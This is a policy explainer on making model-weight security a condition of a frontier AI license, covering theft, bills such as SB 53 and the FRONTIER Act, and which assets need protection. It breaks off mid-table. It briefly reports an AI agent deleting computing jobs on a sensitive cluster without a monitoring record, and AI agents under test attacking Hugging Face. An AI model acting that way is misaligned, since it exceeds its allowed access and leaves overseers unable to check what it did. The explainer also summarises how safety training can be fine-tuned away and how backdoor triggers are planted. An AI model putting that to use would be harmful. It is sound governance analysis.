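# Information security and model weight protection as a condition of a frontier AI license

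## What a security condition is and why a license might carry one

A frontier AI license is a government permission that a developer must hold before it trains, uses or releases one of the most capable AI models. A security condition in such a license requires the developer to protect the model from theft and, in broader versions, from tampering and sabotage. A developer that could not show adequate protection would not get the license, or would lose it. No general licensing law for frontier AI is in force as of December 2026, so the condition is still a proposal, and its parts have to come from bills, company policies and older industries such as defense and nuclear power.

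### Weights, and what a thief can do with them

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a prediction of the next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, so the output is noise at first. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous amount of text, measures how far each prediction is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned.

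Inference is the use of the finished model. Chips load the weights, and the model computes a reply to a user's request without changing them. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training, on far fewer examples, that changes how the model behaves. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The refusal behavior is therefore stored in the same file as the model's abilities, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can try to remove it through further training.

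Training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy of it. RAND (2024), a US research organization that studied how to secure model weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and unpublished methods that went into them. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is the layout of the function, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The file runs to terabytes, which gives defenders some chance to notice or slow a copy on its way out. But copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may miss the theft, and nobody can undo it. RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks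 of models that were among the most capable of their time, pointing to leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024.

### What a license does that other rules do not

A government worried about such thefts has milder tools than a license. It can require developers to disclose how they protect their models, fine them for lapses, or let injured parties and public prosecutors sue. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have combined such tools. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages where a failure of care caused such harm. Under a law of this type, the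 developer decides for itself whether to proceed and can be held liable for the result.

Under a license, the developer must wait for the agency's decision before it proceeds. It also bears the burden of proving that its protection is good enough, whereas in court a prosecutor or plaintiff would have to prove that it was not. After granting the license, the agency can suspend or revoke it, or add new terms as models grow more capable.

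Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how notification and risk assessment requirements could develop into licensing. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment that covers their information security, and eventually need advance approval, as operators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator would block a run unless it was satisfied that the risks were low enough. Security duties would also become stricter, moving from a duty to inform the government to a more demanding written code. To help enforce refusals, Belfield suggests that governments let only compliant companies accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run.

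Requiring permission in advance suits model theft better than it suits many other hazards. Fines and damages can deter harm, and damages can compensate people whose injuries are traced to their cause. But if a foreign intelligence service runs a stolen model in secret, the theft may never be traced to the security lapse that allowed it, and the worst harms could exceed anything a company can pay. The drawback is that developers must wait for an agency that may not understand what it is judging. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who take no position on how strict the substantive rules should be, point to government's shortage of technical expertise in this field.

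### The argument from theft

The case for tying security to the license runs in five steps.

1. The other conditions of a license (refusals, monitoring, limits on who may use the model) take effect through the licensee's control of its own copy.
2. A thief who holds the weights runs the model outside that control.
3. The thief can also train away the safeguards that sit inside the weights.
4. No other condition therefore limits the stolen copy, and protection against theft has to come before the rest.
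5. Much of the resulting harm falls on people other than the developer, so a public rule is in order even though developers already have reasons to guard their models.

The best evidence for the opening step comes from work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because release and theft both end the developer's control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviewed an existing set of safety protocols and found that many assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. None of these measures works once the weights are out. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from CTC at West Point on terrorist misuse of AI, makes the same distinction. It says a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who uses it and for what, but cannot recall a model that has been downloaded.

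An incident at Anthropic shows why the difference between stolen access and stolen weights matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company confirmed in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It could not have cut the contractors off this way if they had copied the weights to their own machines.

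The second step needs a qualification. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the danger at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. RAND's figure of half a cent is consistent with this, because it is the price of a unit of output once someone has a working installation. So a frontier model is worth most to a thief with a data center, which means a state or a large company. A smaller thief can still sell or publish the weights, and publication makes them available to people who could not have stolen them.

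There is strong evidence that a model's safeguards can be removed, though the experiments used older models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper, describes several of them. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing; in another, about a hundred examples were enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the same research to challenge the case for protecting weights. It says that safety training can fail after as few as ten hostile examples, for under 20 cents, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. If so, it argues, protecting the weights leaves the deeper weakness in place. The objection is right about fine-tuning services, and a license that ignored them would be incomplete. But a developer can screen what customers submit, test the altered model, or shut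 the service down. When the weights are public, as *MAIAM* observes, removing safeguards is far cheaper and is irreversible.

The fourth step is the strongest claim, and it is usually overstated. Against an attacker able to steal and run the model, the other conditions protect the public only as well as the weights are secure. But theft does not cancel those conditions where they already apply, since the licensee's own copy still refuses harmful requests and the licensee still monitors its customers. Good security also does not stop others from copying a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs and does not require the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI that China-based companies are using distillation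 against US frontier models.

The other conditions also make theft more tempting, because stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation make it harder to get what one wants from the model through legitimate-looking use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, highlights this point from the company's own account of why weights are getting harder to protect. A license that tightened the rules on use but left security unchanged would push determined attackers toward stealing the weights.

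### Whose loss a theft is

RAND acknowledges that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their weights, but adds that risks from future models may reach the level of national security, which would put the wider public's interests at stake as well. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $50 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. On average, the measure would save the company only $20 million, so the company declines it, even though it would save society as a whole $200 million. The company has made no mistake about its own losses, so a rule would be needed to make it count the losses to others.

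CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes an expert as saying that what happens inside frontier companies now "clearly affects everyone outside of them". The incident was an attack on another company, Hugging Face, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, not a theft of weights, so it supports only the general point that harms can spread beyond the company. The harm to outsiders from a theft also depends on what other models are available. If an equally capable model is already free to download, stealing the weights adds little to the risk the public already faces.

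Some evidence suggests that companies protect their models less than the public interest requires. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is roughly enough to stop criminals but not a capable state. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the risk, and that they should be required to do more. Anthropic disputed the assessments, which it said RAND had made without access to its internal systems. Yet Anthropic's own August report says that its safeguards do not cover attacks by states using novel techniques, and that no frontier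 developer meets that bar.

These facts fit the externality argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that stopping a leading intelligence service is very hard and nobody in the industry has managed it yet. Underspending justifies a requirement, but if the obstacle is technical, a requirement that took effect immediately would amount to a ban. Belfield expects that companies aiming for the highest security levels may need help from their own government's intelligence and security agencies. Both explanations are probably partly true, which is an argument for a condition that tightens on a schedule.

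### Who attacks, and what they do

Attackers fall into three broad groups. Criminals and other private groups want money, publicity or a rival's secrets. These groups can be small. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in 2026. The case shows how few people an intrusion now takes, though a break-in falls short of stealing weights. Insiders are employees and contractors who already have legitimate access. States have money, patience and knowledge of software flaws that the makers have not yet found. The groups can overlap, since a state can recruit or coerce an employee.

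Companies choose which attackers to defend against. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes Anthropic policy text that covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The text leaves out sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. Because this definition is based on access rather than skill, the excluded group includes the employees best placed to copy the weights.

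Besides stealing a model, an attacker might tamper with it or sabotage it. Tampering means altering the weights, or the data and code that produce them, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants, perhaps only when a hidden trigger appears in a request. Sabotage means destroying the model or stopping the work. RAND's study covers only theft and treats the other two as separate problems, while Belfield proposes that developers report how they protect both the weights and the integrity of training.

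The distinction matters for a license because the argument based on theft does not apply to tampering or sabotage. A tampered model stays on the licensee's machines, where monitoring and user limits still apply. The danger is that the public is using a different model from the one the agency approved. Sabotage hurts mainly the company and its customers, so the case for a public rule is weaker unless essential services depend on the model. Sabotage can also be hard to recognize. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes how an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company believed this was an error but could not confirm it because no monitoring record existed. The defenses can also conflict, since spare copies of the weights protect against sabotage but give a thief more files to steal.

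### The parts a condition needs

A legislature has to settle five things to turn the argument into a rule, and the first is which assets developers must protect. Weights are the obvious candidate. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers rather than individual models partly because some risks don't belong to any single model, such as the handling of algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that would help a rival) and sabotage by insiders.

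The condition needs a standard, which in practice must name the attacker that the protection has to defeat. A requirement of "reasonable security" lets the company choose that attacker. The condition also needs a check by someone with the right to inspect the company's systems. Otherwise, every assessment will end as the assessment of Anthropic did, with the company replying that the assessors never saw its systems.

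A duty to report incidents comes next, but a licensee can report only the incidents it notices. Anthropic learned of the contractors' misuse from an outside tip. In a separate lapse, a setting turned off Anthropic's filters against biological misuse for nearly a year, along with the record of what those filters would have caught.

The last part of a security condition is a sanction. Revoking the license after a theft punishes the developer but does nothing about the stolen copy of the weights, so the agency has to be willing to act on poor security before a theft happens. It also needs penalties short of revocation, such as withholding approval for the next training run, because a licensee that expects to lose its business if it reports a theft has a strong reason to report late or avoid looking for one.

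## What laws and bills require now

No US statute in force lets an agency reject a model because its developer protects the weights poorly. Existing state laws mostly require developers to describe their security. European law requires adequate protection but not advance approval. Several bills in Congress would let an agency stop a release, but usually because of what the model can do, and poor security would count only indirectly.

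### Duties to describe security

The first such duty in the United States came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report, among other things, "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that several later laws and bills share. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states took up the subject.

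California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that pass the 10²⁶ threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* as requiring the largest companies to publicly disclose their safety and security protocols.

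The clause covers insiders as well as outside hackers, and tampering as well as theft. It sets no level of protection, so a company that promised to stop only amateurs would comply as long as it kept that promise. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework, so detailed commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets, and security plans are likely candidates. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

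California nearly adopted a stricter rule in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to have protections in place before training began that were appropriate to the model's risks, including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled group, often working for a state, that stays inside a network for months. SB 53 also covers weight security but does not mention these attackers.

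New York's RAISE Act lost similar language. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required protections against unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors", and barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed the bar on deployment. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois joined New York and California in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, describes an emerging consensus behind such laws, centered on having developers write and publish safety frameworks.

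Congress could still override the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have overridden state regulation of frontier model development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), counted three state frontier-developer laws that the draft might override. The draft had its own transparency and audit system. For weight security, it would have required studies, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

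### The European duty to protect

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, regardless of what they write about their security. The law presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. An explanatory recital lists dangers including accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and model theft, and mentions weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure. The duty has applied since August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

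The EU AI Act's requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is vague, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes it more specific for companies that sign the code. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protection should stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the company must set it based on its models' current and expected capabilities.

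Under the code, signatories must therefore protect against at least criminals, other private groups and their own people. They must protect against a foreign intelligence service only if it is an "expected" attacker, and the company makes that judgment first. A March 2025 draft asked for at least the third of RAND's five security levels, but the final code names no level. An appendix lists measures including encryption of stored weights, limits on who can reach them, background checks and outside security reviews. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same ends and may phase in protection as their models become more capable. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

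The EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and fine a provider that refuses. In principle, weak security alone could therefore take a model off the European market. But the provider does not need permission to launch, so the Commission has to find the weakness, usually after the model is on sale, and show that the protection was inadequate. A license would instead require the developer to show that its protection was adequate before launch.

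### S. 5616 and the power to prohibit a release

In December 2024, US Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill is still useful as an example because it covered both weight security and control over releases, but connected them only loosely.

Section 7 would have directed the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the National Security Agency and others, to develop or identify standards to "safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information". Section 8 would have required developers to implement the standards and report on their progress. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have received the reports and could have set up ways to verify them.

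Under a separate procedure for releases, the developer would have tested its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and sent the results to the office. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days. Reviewers would have had to decide whether the developer had done enough to keep the model from producing dangerous outputs, and to ensure that it met the act's other requirements, including the security standards. Yet the office could have prohibited deployment only on the ground that the model "poses insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks to national security".

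A developer with a fairly harmless model and careless security would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day, and perhaps a lawsuit by the attorney general, but no prohibition from the office. The maximum fine comes to $365 million a year, which the largest companies could pay. The office would have had a better argument for prohibiting a dangerous model with careless security. A thief can train safeguards away, so the safeguards on a model that is easy to steal arguably mitigate little. The bill's wording allows that reading but does not require it, and a developer could have answered that the review measures mitigation by what the model outputs.

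The bill also left unclear when the duty to protect weights would begin. It defined a covered model as one that, among other things, "is accessible to users in the United States". A model still in training arguably has no users, so the duty would begin only at release, long after someone could have stolen the weights. But the bill's definition of a developer included anyone who takes steps to begin a training run, which suggests the duty would begin earlier. A license condition would need to state when the duty begins, because a finished checkpoint is as useful to a thief before release as after it.

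S. 5616 would have required notice and given the office a veto, but it would not have created a license, because the office did not have to open a review and developers did not have to wait for a favorable decision. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came closer by forbidding deployment unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation program under the Secretary of Energy. Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, reported that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer with poor security could satisfy this condition by cooperating with the evaluators. The program might also increase the risk of theft, since each copy of the weights given to the government would also need guarding.

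### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The Great American AI Act's rules on frontier oversight became a separate bill within seven weeks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that fast for Congress on any issue. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the five original cosponsors. It is numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

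The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license auditors, not developers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a framework much like California's. The framework would have to cover "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased" when customers use a model online but its weights stay private. The bill omits California's mention of internal and external parties.

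Unlike California's law, the July bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, a difference that could matter more than the wording. The regulations must address every listed topic, including cybersecurity, and the department could use them to specify which attackers a framework must address. A developer might argue that the department may regulate what the framework document says but not how strong the developer's security must be. Like California's law, the bill defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "storage" of a model. A theft that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, would fit that definition if the developer's storage materially contributed to it.

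The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by a licensed private organization. The assessor would judge whether the developer reduces risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Security would be one factor in that judgment, so a very useful model could pass with protection that would cause a less useful one to fail, although a thief would gain at least as much from stealing the more useful model.

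The bill's framework and reporting duties carry financial penalties. A summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general or participating state attorneys general could seek. Under these provisions, a developer that neglected the security promises in its framework would face a fine, but its model would stay available.

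Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own draft, which combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Poor protection of model weights could count as negligence under a duty of care, but it would be grounds for blocking a model only if "unsafe" includes being easy to steal.

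### The bills of December 2026

By early December, there were three stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
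|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, order an emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Withhold the approval that a model needs before release |

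The revised FRONTIER Act is the least likely of the three to stop a model because of poor security. Without a binding federal standard, developers have no required level of protection to meet, so the regulator would have to argue that poor protection made the model itself dangerous, much as under S. 5616.

Whether the SAFE AI Act could make weight protection a condition of a license depends on what the government puts into its standards. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the Act in November and a draft text, which Targeted News Service listed on December 2. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet the standards, and evaluators would test them both before internal use and before release. If the standards covered weight protection, the government could hold back a model before any customer had seen it, which is the right time to prevent theft. However, the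 Commerce Secretary could block a release only if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft's emergency power would start sooner than most of its other measures, which would take 18 months, but it has a narrower purpose. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described it as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An intruder already inside the network that holds the weights might meet that test, but ordinary weak security probably would not. Halting a model's use also does not protect the weights.

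The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service listed as introduced on December 3, is the bill that Hashim and colleagues call "a full-on licensing regime". A security condition needs this kind of approval requirement, because a regulator with security among its criteria could withhold approval unless the developer proved its protection adequate. The comparison in Transformer describes approval as part of a system for evaluating models and mentions no test of how well the developer protects the weights. If approval depended only on the model's behavior, a developer with a well-behaved model would pass even if its security were poor.

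Approval before release comes late, because a company can train a model and use it internally for months while the weights are exposed to theft. Refusing approval would stop the company from selling the model without reducing that exposure. To prevent theft, the agency would need to check security before the training run, or at least before the model was capable enough to be worth stealing.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require developers to get its permission before working on "advanced" AI. The department would decide what counts as advanced. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the department complete access to their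 digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, and that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. Inspectors with that access could find weak security before a model existed, but the permit criteria would determine whether the department could refuse a permit for weak security alone. Wilkins considers the bill important and its support among moderate Democrats uncertain.

An agency would also need the staff to use any of these powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one blueprint for federal oversight, observes that a pre-release check constrains developers only as far as the agency can keep up with releases. The agency in question is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The institute thinks that, with roughly five frontier companies to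 cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

None of these bills is law, and any that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with a Democratic majority.

### Export licenses as a substitute

US export controls already let the Commerce Department require a license to send a listed item abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department used this power to control model weights for the first time, in a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.

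The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a license to send them to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computing power than the most advanced open-weight one. The rule also tied some permissions for large buyers of AI chips to the physical, digital and personnel security of their data centers. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

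Unlike a frontier AI license, an export license governs only transfers that the owner chooses to make, so it protects weights against theft only when the department attaches security terms to it, as it did for data centers in 2025. Those terms did not apply to a developer that kept its weights in the country, however poorly it guarded them.

The department used export licensing again in June 2026, when it required licenses to export Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered foreign employees' access to the models, under a long-standing doctrine called the deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a French citizen, the law treats this as an export to France, even though nothing has left the building. The doctrine ordinarily exempts permanent residents of the United States but covers people on work visas. Such a requirement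 can divide teams at an AI company that recruits researchers from many countries.

The department lifted the requirement within weeks. It came closer to a security condition than anything in the state laws, because it limited who inside a company could use particular models. But it restricted employees by citizenship, so trustworthy foreign employees needed the government's permission to continue working, while an American who meant to sell the weights faced no new obstacle. Restricting access by nationality also doesn't encrypt the weights or keep outside hackers away from them. The episode is better evidence of how fast the government can act against a single company than of how it might secure a model.

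### Whether federal practice already amounts to licensing

In the same month, the White House took the opposite position in Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing. Roll Call described the reviews set up by the order as voluntary. On paper, then, a US developer can train and release a frontier model without the federal government's permission.

Observers disagree about whether that is still true in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Jacobs, by contrast, said in her office's November release that "the companies write their own rules", and Wilkins calls the industry unchecked by any higher authority in the country.

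The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by licensing. In law, a license requirement exists when proceeding without permission is an offense, and no statute makes it an offense to release a frontier model without federal approval. Those who say the country already has licensing are right that companies are under pressure to comply with government requests. A company may comply because it fears what an unfriendly government could do with the powers it does have. The June export requirement gave every developer a reason to take such requests seriously, even though the department soon withdrew it.

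The one advantage of informal approval for weight security is speed. Officials could ask for better protection next week, while the SAFE AI Act's main measures would begin a year and a half after passage. But an informal demand need not come with a written standard or a right of appeal. Even under S. 5616, a developer whose model the office prohibited would have received an explanation, could have asked for a second review within 90 days, and could have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. A company cannot plan a costly rebuilding of its systems around a standard that may change at any time, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for strong security, weak security or none.

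## Which assets the condition would protect

The laws and bills on frontier AI security mostly name a single asset, the model's weights. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the Illinois act as requiring large developers to safeguard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access from January 2027. For a license condition, "model weights" is too narrow, since a thief can also get much of a model's value from the key that decrypts the weights or the method that produced them. The term is also too vague, because a spam filter has weights, and so does every partly trained, altered or compressed copy of a frontier model. A security team has to know which of these files the condition covers before it can protect them.

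### The model and its copies

The final weights are a clear case for protection. A thief who copies them has a working model, and regulators can specify them in a rule because the developer knows which model it sells.

Checkpoints are harder to keep track of than the final model. Developers save them at intervals during training so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash, and researchers copy them for experiments. A late checkpoint is nearly as capable as the final model, and an early one saves a thief part of the training cost. Developers usually teach refusals near the end, so a stolen checkpoint may lack safeguards. A rule can identify each checkpoint by the run and step listed in the training records.

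A fine-tuned version of a model is worth about as much to a thief as the original. But a rule that identified the original by a digital fingerprint of its file would miss the fine-tuned version, because changing a single number changes the fingerprint. Compressing the model also changes it. Quantization, a common compression method, stores each weight less precisely, and going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites combinations of methods that have shrunk some models by large factors with tolerable losses in quality. A compressed copy is easier to smuggle out and cheaper to run, so the rule has to cover weights in any format.

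An add-on file holds only the changes that fine-tuning made. In low-rank adaptation, a widely used technique, the developer leaves a large table of weights W as it is, trains two thin tables B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B is 10,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 10,000, the add-on holds 320,000 numbers, or about 0.3 percent as many. A file that small is easy to steal, but it does nothing without the model it modifies, so its value to a thief depends on whether the thief has that model. An add-on that gave a freely downloadable model dangerous skills would need protection even though the model itself did not.

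Frontier companies also routinely distill their own models to offer customers smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The smaller model, called the student, gets its weights from its own training run and may have a different architecture from the larger model, called the teacher. Comparing the two sets of weights may therefore not reveal the connection, so a rule has to rely on the developer's records. A stolen student could be anything from a simple phone assistant to a model close to the teacher in capability.

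### Keys, code and data

An encryption key is the smallest of these assets. A common type is 256 bits long and would fit on a slip of paper, but a thief who has both the key and a copy of the encrypted weights has the model. A rule can easily identify keys by what they decrypt.

Training code helps a thief repeat the developer's work, given enough chips, data and skilled staff. Programmers may keep copies on their own machines, and much of the code is routine or already public, so a rule covering all of it would apply the same controls to ordinary software as to the few parts that matter. Much training data also comes from public sources, and its value lies in how the developer selected and cleaned it. The data needs protection against tampering as well as theft.

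Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a broader list. Their draft comes from a nonprofit task force that wants frontier developers to be able to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It covers four kinds of asset:

- models that pass a capability threshold
- research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models
- inputs, which an attacker could poison
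- outputs, which a rival could use to distill or reverse-engineer the model

The draft also calls for dual authorization for sensitive operations, especially those involving covered models or the keys that protect them. The level of protection varies across the listed assets. Only systems that work directly with covered weights go into weight enclaves, while research can continue elsewhere on an isolated network.

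Including outputs is useful because a thief who stole a large store of the model's answers could train a student model on them without sending the original model any requests. But an agency could not copy the list into a license as it stands. Each organization sets its own capability threshold, so a licensee could choose a high one. The list also covers research that could help an adversary build comparable models, a description that fits much of what an AI company knows.

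### Why algorithmic secrets are hard to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's 2024 study of model weights to algorithmic secrets. They call these secrets "algorithmic insights" and define them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more cheaply, but excludes weights, raw data sets and public knowledge. The team reviewed the literature and consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025.

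Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. For language models, that amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model a thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately. To use the method, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

Ideas are harder to confine than weights. A developer can keep weights on a limited set of servers, and even the second of RAND's five security levels for weights bans them from laptops. But a training recipe may exist as code, in a design document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and each form is open to a different kind of theft. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak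 through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

The study lists 44 methods of attack. Six are specific to insights, including drawing employees out in conversation and reading over their shoulders. A camera pointed at a screen can capture a page of training settings, though it is a poor way to steal terabytes of weights. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip at a conference or among friends. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. An AI coding assistant with broad access may also reveal one team's secrets to another.

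The study sets out five insight security levels, each of which adds to the measures of the levels below it. It illustrates them with a hypothetical company that has a secret training recipe. A researcher on another team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Main measures added | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
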